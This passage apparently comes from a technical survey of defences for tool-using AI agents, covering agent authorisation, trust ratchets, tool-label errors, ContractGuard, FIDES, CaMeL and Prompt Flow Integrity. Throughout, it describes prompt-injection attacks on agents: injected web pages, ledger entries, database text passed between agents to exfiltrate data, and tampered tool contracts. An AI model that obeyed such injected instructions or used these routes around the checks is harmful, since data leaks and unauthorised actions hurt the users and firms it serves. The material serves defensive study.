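Official US guidance is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST, the government's standards agency, released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments on topics including the identification, authorisation and auditing of agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST summarises the comments and invites more on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which has no finished guidance yet.

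Better standards still wouldn't cover everything in the office. If the travel agent's request reaches the coordinator as ordinary text and the coordinator acts on it with its own token, the authorisation server receives no sign of the travel agent's involvement. If the owner's research leads the coordinator to an injected web page, the page's author has no token, so the chain contains only the owner and the coordinator. Both may use change_access, but the context label covers this case.

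### Trust that depends on behaviour

A system could adjust an agent's trust level based on its behavior rather than decide it in advance. This is appealing because behavior is more closely related to trustworthiness than a signature is.

Kasselman and colleagues include a limited version, in which systems warn one another about suspected misuse or increased risk. A service that receives a warning should restrict access, for example by ending the session or reducing the agent's privileges. They don't define a numerical score or a way for an agent to earn more access through good conduct.

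The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a submission to NIST, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of safe behaviour, and that agents should need a behavioural safety certificate before they act in sensitive settings. The certificate would address the right question, but a change to the agent's model, instructions or tools could alter its behaviour and make the test results obsolete.

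Lowering trust after bad behaviour is much safer than raising it after good behaviour. A malicious vendor can make its agent behave perfectly until it is given access to the payroll. Even for an honest agent, a hundred runs without incident are weak evidence of how it will behave the first time it reads a well-written prompt injection. An attacker can also repeat a forbidden action until it looks normal, as Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

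### Cloudflare's rule: do not trust the run

Silverlock proposes not trusting runs at all. Its model is inspired by BeyondCorp, Google's design for company networks, in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the office network. Similarly, permission for one action does not count towards permission for the agent's next one. The system judges every action by the agent's identity, its task and the protected resources the task has already touched.

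Before the task starts, the system computes a ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent), further limited by the resource owners' policies.

A person or an authorised system defines the template in advance, listing what this type of task requires. Unlike SEAgent and AgentGuard, this design denies anything the template doesn't list. The agent receives a credential that expires when the task ends.

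During the task, permissions can only shrink. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. "Trust" here means what the task can still do, and it isn't a judgement about the model's reliability. Silverlock illustrates it with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. The ceiling allows the agent to fetch the report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team's channel. It lasts ten minutes.
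2. The agent fetches the report. Policy classifies the report as protected, so the system withholds it from the model and first removes access to the processor and its support desk.
3. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the model receives the report and goes on to read the ledgers.
4. A ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the system denies the call, although the original ceiling allowed it.

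The summary can't carry the account history either. It has a fixed format for statuses and totals, with no free-text field.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters when parts of a task run in parallel. If the model received the report first, another process in the same task might still have an open connection to the processor. The system therefore cancels or finishes older work and closes these connections before it releases the data. If any component fails to confirm, the system does not release the data.

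Nobody can restore the lost permissions during the task, even by approving a request. The work has to continue in a new task, and protected data moved into it keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers them. This prevents a tired user from removing the protection by approving a request, but it will annoy people whose requests were legitimate. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet also blocks harmless activity.

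In the office, a template for booking travel wouldn't include change_access, so a web page with injected instructions couldn't trigger that tool, however much the firm trusted the coordinator. If the owner's task does include changing access rights, the template has to permit the tool, and the firm would need to declare that reading an untrusted page removes that permission. The ratchet supports such rules, though Silverlock designed it mainly to prevent data theft.

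The proposal still requires some judgements about agents. Somebody has to choose *P*(agent), and if a firm gives the travel agent fewer permissions than the coordinator, it has ranked the two, even if it doesn't write down a number. Silverlock rejects the idea that a good rank or a clean start should exempt an agent's later actions from checks. Rule A is compatible with that, because it makes high trust a condition for certain calls without exempting the agent from other rules.

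The model also assumes that each task has one effective authority, but an agent in a shared channel may work for both Alice, who can see revenue data, and Bob, who can't. Limiting the agent to data both may see would make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock says nobody can yet solve this problem end to end with confidence, and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8 to 50.9 per cent.

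### Do graded trust levels improve outcomes?

None of these proposals includes evidence that they do. Sharif describes a protocol but reports no test of whether L3 agents cause less harm than L1 agents. Silverlock reports no measurements for the Agent Access Model. The only test of SEAgent's two-value label for agents was the smart-lock case.

The evidence for narrow scope is better than the evidence for trust levels, since Hagverdiyev's task-limited credentials stopped every harmful request without using trust levels. A firm with time for only one improvement should probably shorten its tokens' lifetimes and narrow their scope rather than design a five-point trust scale.

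A useful experiment would first test whether an agent's trust level predicts how many harmful calls it requests. Reviewers would assign levels to a varied set of agents, including some built to misbehave, without seeing the test attacks. The researchers would then give every agent the same tools, tasks and permissions, and count the harmful calls each one requested. Agents with higher levels should request fewer if the levels measure trustworthiness. If L3 agents follow injected instructions as often as L0 agents, the scale measures only identity.

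The next step would be to enforce the levels and compare the results with task-limited scope alone, recording successful attacks and unfinished legitimate tasks. Because stricter rules block more calls, they will stop some attacks even if the levels are meaningless. To account for this, the researchers could shuffle the levels among the agents and rerun the tests. The number of agents at each level would stay the same, so any advantage of the real assignment over the shuffled ones would have to come from the reviewers' judgement.

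## What happens when a tool's label is wrong or false

A policy engine can't detect a wrong label. If someone at the office sets the impact level of change_access to "low", Rule A lets the travel agent create accounts, and the log shows an ordinary, permitted call. Each row below changes one of the office's labels and leaves the others correct.

| Wrong label | Result under Rules A, B and C |
|---|---|
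| change_access has a low impact level | The travel agent can call it, and so can a coordinator that has read an injected web page |
| read_payroll returns low-sensitivity data | The travel agent can read the salaries, and the coordinator can email them to anyone |
| send_email is internal | Rule B never blocks an email |
| search_web returns trusted text | An injected web page can make the coordinator call change_access |
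| search_web returns high-sensitivity data | The travel agent can't search for hotels, and the coordinator can't email a client after a search |

People would notice the last mistake within a day, because it stops their work. The other four produce no error message, so complaints will tend to make labels more permissive, whether or not the stricter label was right.

A tool's label may be wrong because the person who set it made a mistake, the tool has changed since, or the tool's provider lied. The label may also be missing because nobody set one.

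### Honest mistakes

Ji and colleagues tested how well a language model can label tools for SEAgent. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators the same descriptions of 80 tools from InjecAgent, including inputs and outputs. The model and the humans assigned the five labels independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

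κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Label | κ |
|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 |
| Integrity | 0.92 |
| Action | 0.89 |
| Privacy | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.95 |

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The model and the humans differ on about one in twenty of the published labels. When they differ on sensitivity, the model's rating is usually higher, which would block more calls than necessary.

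The exception is a tool that opens web pages. The human annotators labelled it EXECUTE and MODERATE because it could take the user to a phishing site, while the model labelled it READ and LOW. With the model's labels, SEAgent's policy against injected tool results would not apply, so an injected email could send the agent to any site the attacker chose.

Some of the human labels are also questionable. The annotators rated the tool that reads a shared Google calendar PERSONAL but LOW. Under the instructions that Ji and colleagues gave the model, a tool that reads private data should be HIGH, and the model's label was HIGH. SEAgent's policy against data theft covers only tools that are both PERSONAL and HIGH, so under the human label it doesn't protect the shared calendar. The policy against injected tool results would still stop an agent from emailing the calendar's contents, because the calendar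 tool is external and unfiltered. But an operator who relaxed that policy so that agents could answer emails would remove the calendar's only protection. The researchers used the human labels wherever they differed from the model's.

The SEAgent paper concludes that people can adopt most of the model's labels after a review and minor corrections. That is probably less work than labelling from scratch, but the paper doesn't report how long either method took. One label in twenty is wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't know which ones still has to check all 400. The attack tests also used corrected labels, so SEAgent's attack success rate of zero doesn't show what the rate would be with the model's uncorrected labels.

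Tools can be hard to label correctly even with access to their source code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models classify 366 tools from MCP servers, with the code available to both. The models agreed on how a tool handles confirmation in 95 per cent of cases (κ = 0.93), but on whether it is destructive in only 89 per cent (κ = 0.70). Two human annotators then reviewed 60 of the tools. They were sure whether 56 of them were destructive, and disagreed with the models' label on five of those. In all five cases, the models had labelled the tool's action destructive, but the humans considered it reversible or harmless.

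Harm was the hardest thing to agree on in both studies, probably because it depends on judgement as well as on what the code does. Unfortunately, all four of SEAgent's policies depend on its sensitivity label, and Rules A and C depend on the impact level.

### The Wikipedia tool

In SEAgent's two false positives, the agent looked something up with the Wikipedia tool, which is labeled UNFILTERED, and SEAgent then blocked its attempt to record health data or register an appointment.

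Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool TRUSTED in a real deployment. That would fix both cases, but it contradicts their own labelling instructions, which classify anything published directly from public channels as UNFILTERED. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the label applies to everything the tool returns, whichever tool the agent calls next. An instruction that a stranger added to an article could then trigger any tool the agent has, including one that transfers money.

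"Trusted" is a misleading word here because the integrity label indicates only whether an attacker could have written the text. An operator might reasonably call Wikipedia a trusted source, since it is accurate enough for many purposes, but an attacker clearly could have written some of its text.

A better fix is to keep the label and add an "ask" policy for the path from Wikipedia to the appointment tool. The user could then review the proposed appointment and approve it, while transfers would remain blocked after a Wikipedia search. However, the user would have to confirm each appointment, and the operator would have to write a policy for each combination of tools that people need.

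### Missing labels

Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry, using a snapshot from 27 July 2026. Of these tools, 26.0 per cent had no annotations. But a single publisher supplied 45.0 per cent of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Of the remaining tools, 47.2 per cent had no annotations.

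The publisher gave most of its tools much the same values, so a completed field is weak evidence that anyone considered that particular tool. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so their census shows how common annotations are but not how many are correct.

When a label is missing, the outcome depends on the system's default.

| System | Default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | allow a call that no policy matches | a policy may fail to match because a label is missing |
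| MCP | assume the tool is destructive and open-world | few applications act on the assumption |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | treat a tool's result as untrusted and public | confidential data can leave |

In SEAgent, the effect of a missing label depends on each rule's condition. If the engine treats a missing label as an empty value, the condition `sensitivity=="HIGH"` is false for an unlabelled tool, but `sensitivity!="LOW"` is true. SEAgent's two policies against injected tool results and data theft use the first form, so they would ignore an unlabelled tool. The policies for poisoned databases and untrusted agents use the second form and would block it. An operator can avoid the problem by refusing to install any tool that lacks a label.

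MCP's default for a missing hint is much stricter, but software rarely applies it. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source agent applications and development kits. By default, 32 had no step where a person approves a tool call. In 39 of the 41, a destructive hint didn't affect whether the call ran, so the default for a missing hint had no effect either.

They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the set. In an estimated 60.7 per cent of pairs, the tool would run without any enforced approval. If every application asked the user about each tool that wasn't annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4 per cent. But users would also be asked about non-destructive tools in 82.6 per cent of pairs, up from 32.5 per cent now.

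The remaining 5.4 per cent comes from destructive tools whose annotations declare them safe. This partly reflects a disagreement over definitions. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, while MCP's hint treats a tool that only adds something as non-destructive, so an honest provider of an email tool could fall into this group. The estimate leaves out tools that the researchers' automatic search missed. With those included, the figure for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6 per cent.

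When a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's default restricts the tool for integrity but not for confidentiality, although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed, meaning that it restricts unlabeled tools. Suppose the office uses Agent Framework and forgets to label read_payroll. It has set change_access to refuse untrusted context. It lets send_email and search_web run in an untrusted context, but limits both to public data. The table shows what happens when the coordinator reads the payroll and then makes another call.

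| Next call | read_payroll labelled trusted and private | read_payroll unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| change_access, at the owner's request | allowed | denied |
| send_email, with the payroll, to a stranger | denied | allowed |
| search_web, with a salary in the query | denied | allowed |

The missing label reverses all three decisions. The owner can't change access rights, because the framework treats the firm's own payroll as untrusted, but the payroll can leave by either route because the framework treats it as public.

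If the unlabelled result inherited its inputs' label instead, a trusted request would make the payroll trusted, and the owner's change would go through. The payroll would still be public, so the email would go through too.

By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the main model and gives it a reference instead, which makes a leak less direct. However, the agent can open hidden text with the `inspect_variable` tool, and the text's public label would not stop the email.

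The office can change the default for unlabelled results to `private`. Every web search then blocks outside email until somebody labels `search_web` as public. This is a nuisance, but people will notice it and fix it, whereas a missing payroll label may go unnoticed.

Microsoft suggests testing a new configuration with enforcement switched off and reading the log of calls it would have blocked. This is a good way to find labels that are too strict. It won't find the missing payroll label, because without that label the email breaks no rule and never appears in the log.

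### Labels that go out of date

A label can be correct when the operator sets it and become wrong later. Suppose the office's payroll service adds a comments field that employees fill in. The read_payroll tool keeps the same name, description and parameters, and the firm still labels its results as trusted. But an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen password, can now put instructions in the results that the coordinator reads.

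SEAgent is vulnerable to this problem because its labels don't change while the system runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that future versions could infer labels from a tool's history. These labels would reflect some changes, but the same call could get different decisions on different days, which would make past decisions harder to audit.

A simpler precaution is to store a fingerprint of each tool's definition and treat the tool as unlabelled if the definition changes. This catches a new parameter or a rewritten description, but not new code behind the old definition. If the firm runs the server, it can also pin the code to one version and review each update before installing it, although that delays security fixes. If the provider runs the server, the firm can't prevent the code from changing.

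### When a provider or an attacker lies

SEAgent's threat model excludes lying providers by assuming that all tools come from a trusted source. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) drops that assumption and studies what happens when somebody tampers with a tool's declared properties.

The tested system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), hides tools the agent doesn't need. Each tool has a contract that lists its preconditions (what must be true before it runs), its effects (what it makes true), its risk level and the authorisation it requires. RACG uses these contracts to plan the most efficient route from the current state to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool on that route. If that tool is high-risk and lacks the required authorisation, RACG hides it too. The model can't call a hidden tool, however persuasive an injected instruction is.

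An attacker who can edit the contracts doesn't need to manipulate the model, because RACG treats whatever the contracts declare as true. To find out which fields matter most, Iyer and Babu changed each field separately for eight high-risk tools in a simulated registry of 100. They had the simulated agent follow every injected instruction to represent the worst case.

| Changed fields | Attack success rate |
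|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects together | 1.00 |
| Risk level alone | 0.25 |
| Authorisation alone | 0.25 |
| Preconditions alone | 0.00 |
| Effects alone | 0.00 |

Changing the risk label alone can defeat RACG, as the 0.25 in the table shows, although the paper's main claim is that it doesn't. The claim held in a separate test with tools unrelated to the user's task, where all 24 attempts failed. In the table's test, some of the tools were probably already on the route to the goal, so the risk level was one of the few things keeping them hidden.

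Iyer and Babu also conclude that false effects are more dangerous than a false risk label. Their figures support this only when the attacker changes the preconditions as well. Changing the effects alone achieved nothing, so it was less dangerous than changing the risk label.

The finding doesn't carry over to SEAgent or to the office's rules. RACG considers a tool's risk only after determining that the task needs the tool. Rule A doesn't check for need, so a false impact level on change_access is enough to let the travel agent use it. The firm could add a check against the user's task, as in MetaPermit or Progent, and a false label would then matter mainly for tasks that call for the tool. But MetaPermit's model also reads the provider's description of each tool, which a dishonest provider can falsify too.

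### ContractGuard

Iyer and Babu propose a defence called ContractGuard, which sits between the tool registry and RACG. It relies on a signed reference copy of every contract and makes three checks:

1. If a contract doesn't have a trusted signature, ContractGuard uses the reference copy. It removes the tool if there isn't one.
2. If a signed contract differs from the reference copy in its preconditions, effects, risk or authorisation, ContractGuard restores the reference values.
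3. After a tool runs, ContractGuard discards any effect that the contract didn't declare, so that RACG can't rely on it in later decisions.

The researchers tried 256 combinations of tampering on each of the eight tools. With only the first check, or the first two, some combination succeeded against seven of them. (They excluded the eighth because the task could legitimately authorise it.) With all three checks, no combination succeeded. The search also revealed that an earlier version had left some contract fields unchecked, so they extended the second check to cover them.

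They then replaced the simulated agent with six commercial and open-weight models. The two attacks they tried had success rates of 1.00 and 0.88 on every model without ContractGuard, and zero with it. When the contracts were honest, ContractGuard removed no tools and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

These are strong results for a simulation, where every effect of a tool is a variable that ContractGuard can inspect. A real payroll tool could return the right figures and also send a copy to someone else, and a program that checks only the returned figures would miss this. The third check also runs after the tool does, so it can stop an undeclared effect from unlocking further calls but can't recall an email already sent. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this limit. They add that an attacker who can alter the reference copy defeats the whole system, and that they haven't measured how much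 the checks would slow a real deployment.

ContractGuard doesn't correct honest mistakes either. If the firm signs a reference copy that lists change_access as low-risk, ContractGuard will enforce the wrong value and undo any unsigned correction.

### What the remedies cost

No single remedy covers every kind of bad label.

| Remedy | Mistakes | Missing labels | Outdated labels | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
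| The operator reviews each tool | finds some | fills them in | only if repeated | only if the reviewer can check the code |
| A trusted party signs the labels | no help | no help | detects a changed definition | detects tampering after signing |
| A program compares declared and observed behaviour | finds some | can suggest a value | if the change is visible | if the behaviour is visible |
| The client ignores labels from unknown servers | avoids the provider's | applies a default | avoids the provider's | avoids the provider's |

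Because review takes time, an operator can start with the permissive labels, which would do the most damage if they were wrong. In the labelling experiment by Ji and colleagues, the model rated fewer than ten of the 80 tools LOW, wrongly including the tool that opens web pages. Checking only those ratings would have caught that error, but not the mistake about the shared calendar, which the human reviewers made.

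Signing requires somebody to manage keys, revoke lost ones and protect the reference copies, and Iyer and Babu assume this infrastructure already exists. A dishonest provider can also sign false labels. Signing is more useful when the office signs its own labels after a review, because nobody can then alter them unnoticed.

The firm can check a tool's behaviour against its label by running the tool in a test environment or monitoring it in use. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients disable a tool that departs from its declared contract, rank it lower or switch to a safer alternative. However, a realistic test environment is expensive, and a malicious tool may behave well during the test. Monitoring may reveal the problem only after the damage is done. Both methods also work much better for checking effects than for checking confidentiality.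 A test can show that change_access creates accounts, but the firm decides whether salaries are secret.

Ignoring labels from unknown servers takes almost no work to implement, but the client then depends on its default and may have to prompt the user about every new tool. Yao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the client skips the prompt only for tools marked read-only. The user is then still prompted about destructive tools falsely labeled non-destructive, but not about those falsely labeled read-only.

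For the office, the safest default is to treat an unknown tool as high-impact, external and a source of untrusted, highly sensitive data. Under this default, the travel agent can't call a newly installed weather tool, and the coordinator loses change_access and outside email after using it to check the forecast. The tool is nearly useless until somebody labels it, which should take a few minutes.

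## How much legitimate work the rules block, and what reduces it

Correct labels also block legitimate work, because an agent's context label covers everything it has read, including material irrelevant to its next call. Suppose every label in the office is correct, and the coordinator handles a morning's requests from the owner in one conversation. The firm uses Rule C and the version of Rule B with reader sets, and treats a web search as text sent to everyone.

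| Request, in order | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up a venue's opening hours on the web | allowed | the coordinator has read nothing yet |
| 2. Give a new employee access to the shared calendar | denied | the context has been untrusted since request 1 |
| 3. Look up what the firm paid a temporary worker | allowed | the coordinator may read the payroll |
| 4. Email the venue to ask about parking | denied | the venue may not read the payroll |
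| 5. Search the web for caterers | denied | the public may not read the payroll |
| 6. Email a payroll summary to the accountant | allowed | the accountant may read the payroll |
| 7. Count the staff in the payroll and email the number to a caterer | denied | the caterer may not read the payroll |

None of the four denials stopped an attack or a leak. The number of denials depends on the order of the requests. If the owner had made request 2 first and left the payroll until after requests 4 and 5, only the headcount would have failed.

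More precise tracking would allow most of the legitimate work that the rules now block, but nobody can trace which parts of the context a language model's output depends on. If an agent reads payroll data and then writes an email about parking, the policy engine has to treat the email as if the payroll data affected it.

Costa and colleagues mention a less pessimistic labeling method from earlier work, which FIDES doesn't use. An analysis picks out the messages that influenced a response, and the application queries the model again with only those messages. The second response can have a less restrictive label because the model never received the other messages. However, an omitted message could still have influenced which ones the analysis kept.

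Under the pessimistic assumption, the rules block much legitimate work. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, its completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent, with no attacker present.

### Hiding text from the main model

An application can avoid raising the context label by keeping restricted text out of the context. In FIDES, this works as follows:

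1. A tool returns a result with a more restrictive label than the context.
2. FIDES stores the result in a variable and adds only the variable's name, such as `#search_web_0`, to the conversation. The context label stays the same because the model hasn't read the text.
3. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call.
4. Before that call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and its label, and the policy engine checks both.

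In the office, the opening hours would stay in a variable, and the application could show them to the owner directly. The coordinator's context would still be trusted, so request 2 would succeed. If the payroll figure also stayed in a variable, requests 4 and 5 would succeed too.

A call and its arguments can have different labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for an email but accept an untrusted body. An attacker can't choose who receives the email but can still write part of it. If the owner asks the coordinator to forward three emails to a colleague, the coordinator will forward them without reading them, even if one contains a phishing link. A policy that requires a trusted body would prevent this, but it would also stop the coordinator from forwarding any email from a stranger.

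Variables alone are enough only if the agent can complete the task without knowing what the text says. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final answer would complete it whatever the data contains. They divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks into three groups.

| Suite | Variables are enough | A model must read the text, but the sequence of calls is fixed | The next call depends on the text |
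|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

### A second model without tools

For the middle group, the application can have a second model read the text. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model instead. The quarantined model has no tools, so an injected instruction can't make it send or delete anything.

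To summarise three emails and post the summary, the main model passes the variable containing the emails to the quarantined model, gets back a new variable containing the summary, and posts that. The attacker can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to leave the summary empty.

If the next call depends on the text, the main model has to learn something about it. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

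1. The main model asks whether the emails contain a meeting request and accepts only yes or no.
2. It reads the answer.
3. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable.
4. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction but enough to decide whether the meeting goes into the calendar. In step 4, the attacker can also choose the participants unless the policy requires trusted arguments.

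The firm could release the caterer's headcount the same way, with a policy that declassifies small numbers. A limit of 100 would block a full salary, but 45 could be a headcount or a salary in thousands. Restricting the type therefore limits how much information leaves but doesn't ensure that it is harmless.

### What FIDES gained and lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo suites, with GPT-4o as both the main and the quarantined model. They didn't test constrained answers, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks. The table gives the average completion rate over five runs without attacks.

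| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

According to the paper, FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner. That figure is the difference between the averages in the last two columns, 42 per cent for the basic planner and 50 per cent for FIDES. The agent with no checks averages 84 per cent, so hiding text recovered about a fifth of the tasks lost to the checks.

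In the travel suite, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES, however, relied on variables that GPT-4o often misused. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks. Its average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points.

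The policy caused some failures by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from the model's mistakes, such as listing all the Slack channels when the user had already named the right one.

The researchers tested security with AgentDojo's Tool Knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks and never against FIDES with them. Hiding text thus prevented most of the attacks, but the checks provided the security guarantee.

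AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attempts that the policy blocked, actions it permitted, and attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing the tool calls or leaking confidential data. A user who receives a falsified summary might still consider that an attack.

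### CaMeL: write the whole plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a stricter version of the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call. A quarantined model processes any untrusted text.

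FIDES plans one step at a time. Its main model can open a variable, but doing so restricts what it can do next. CaMeL's main model can't revise the plan after reading a tool result, so CaMeL can't carry out a to-do list whose contents it learns only during the task. The fixed plan also prevents an injected instruction from adding a call to the program, although untrusted data can determine which existing branch runs. An attacker can still supply values for the planned calls, such as the false ID in the front-door test, unless a data policy prevents it.

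*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, but later papers report a larger drop in task completion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce AgentDojo task completion by up to 30 per cent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on the same tasks and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models.

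The loss may shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to specialised agents. On 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, using CaMeL in every agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to document the structure of each tool's output, because CaMeL's program must process results that the planning model hasn't seen.

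They ran CaMeL without data policies, so these losses exclude any legitimate calls that such policies would block. The attack results likewise cover only CaMeL's control over the sequence of calls.

Even that control failed when agents passed work to one another. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents stored the text in variables and followed their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary, with the injected instruction still in it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and wrote a program that sent the email.

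In the proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, a request between agents carries trusted instructions in a message and data in a separate set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
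| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are attack success rates. The low rate remaining in the middle column doesn't show that the weakness is minor, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit it. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL did, so most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself.

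### Prompt Flow Integrity: two agents with different privileges

Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), divides the work between two agents. The trusted agent serves the user and has an access token for every tool, but it sees untrusted text only as a numbered reference. When the task requires reading that text, the trusted agent starts an untrusted agent with a fresh context, a question and a format for the answer.

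Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES or CaMeL, the untrusted agent may have tools, as long as they don't expose anything sensitive. In the office, the coordinator could have a helper that searches the web but can't read the payroll or change access rights. A web page with injected instructions could misdirect the helper's searches and falsify its answer, but it couldn't use the coordinator's permissions.

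PFI alerts the user before untrusted text enters a privileged call or the final answer. It also alerts the user when the trusted agent needs to follow instructions in that text, for example to install a program from an online guide. If the user approves, the instructions enter the trusted agent's context and PFI treats them as trusted. This lets PFI complete tasks that CaMeL can't, but the protection then depends on the user's judgement.

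The researchers modified AgentDojo to include more data from sources that attackers can manipulate. With GPT-4o, PFI completed 61.86 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81.44 per cent for an ordinary agent. In 54.63 per cent of the 108 examined tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI did not, the model used a reference incorrectly. In another 21.30 per cent, it wrote a poor question for the untrusted agent. Much of the loss therefore came from these two kinds of mistake and might shrink with training. PFI also took 63 per cent longer and used 91 per cent more tokens.

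PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every call. Kim and colleagues report no false alerts, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged tool. An alert about sending a harmless news summary to a coworker therefore counts as correct, although the user would probably call it unnecessary.

### Labelling fields and clearing the context

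With separate labels for each field, an application has to hide less. For example, a mail server can verify a sender's address, so the coordinator could read who sent an email while the body stayed in a variable. The coordinator could then sort mail by sender without making its context untrusted.

This gives up security if an attacker can influence a field that looks safe. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The FIDES tests treated the transactions' amounts and dates as trusted and hid the descriptions. The agent considered a large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. An amount can't contain an instruction, but anyone who sends the user money chooses it, so an attacker could trigger the user's own instruction by sending a large payment.

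Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. That rule is clear, but a firm can't apply it because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will target. It would have to hide some fields that no AgentDojo attack targeted, which could block more work than the published results suggest. However, the researchers also treated every email body as untrusted, while a firm might trust messages from its own staff, which could reduce the amount of work blocked.

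Starting a new context for each request would also reduce the spread of labels. In the office example, it would allow requests 2, 4 and 5, but not the headcount request, which needs both the payroll and an outside email. As with SEAgent's rounds, if a follow-up request needs earlier text, the system would have to bring back that text with its original label.

Microsoft is considering labels for Agent Framework that become less restrictive when an application shortens a long conversation. This would be safe if the application deleted the untrusted text and everything the model had derived from it, but not if it replaced the text with a summary, because the summary could preserve an injected instruction.

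### Prudentia: planning with the policy in view

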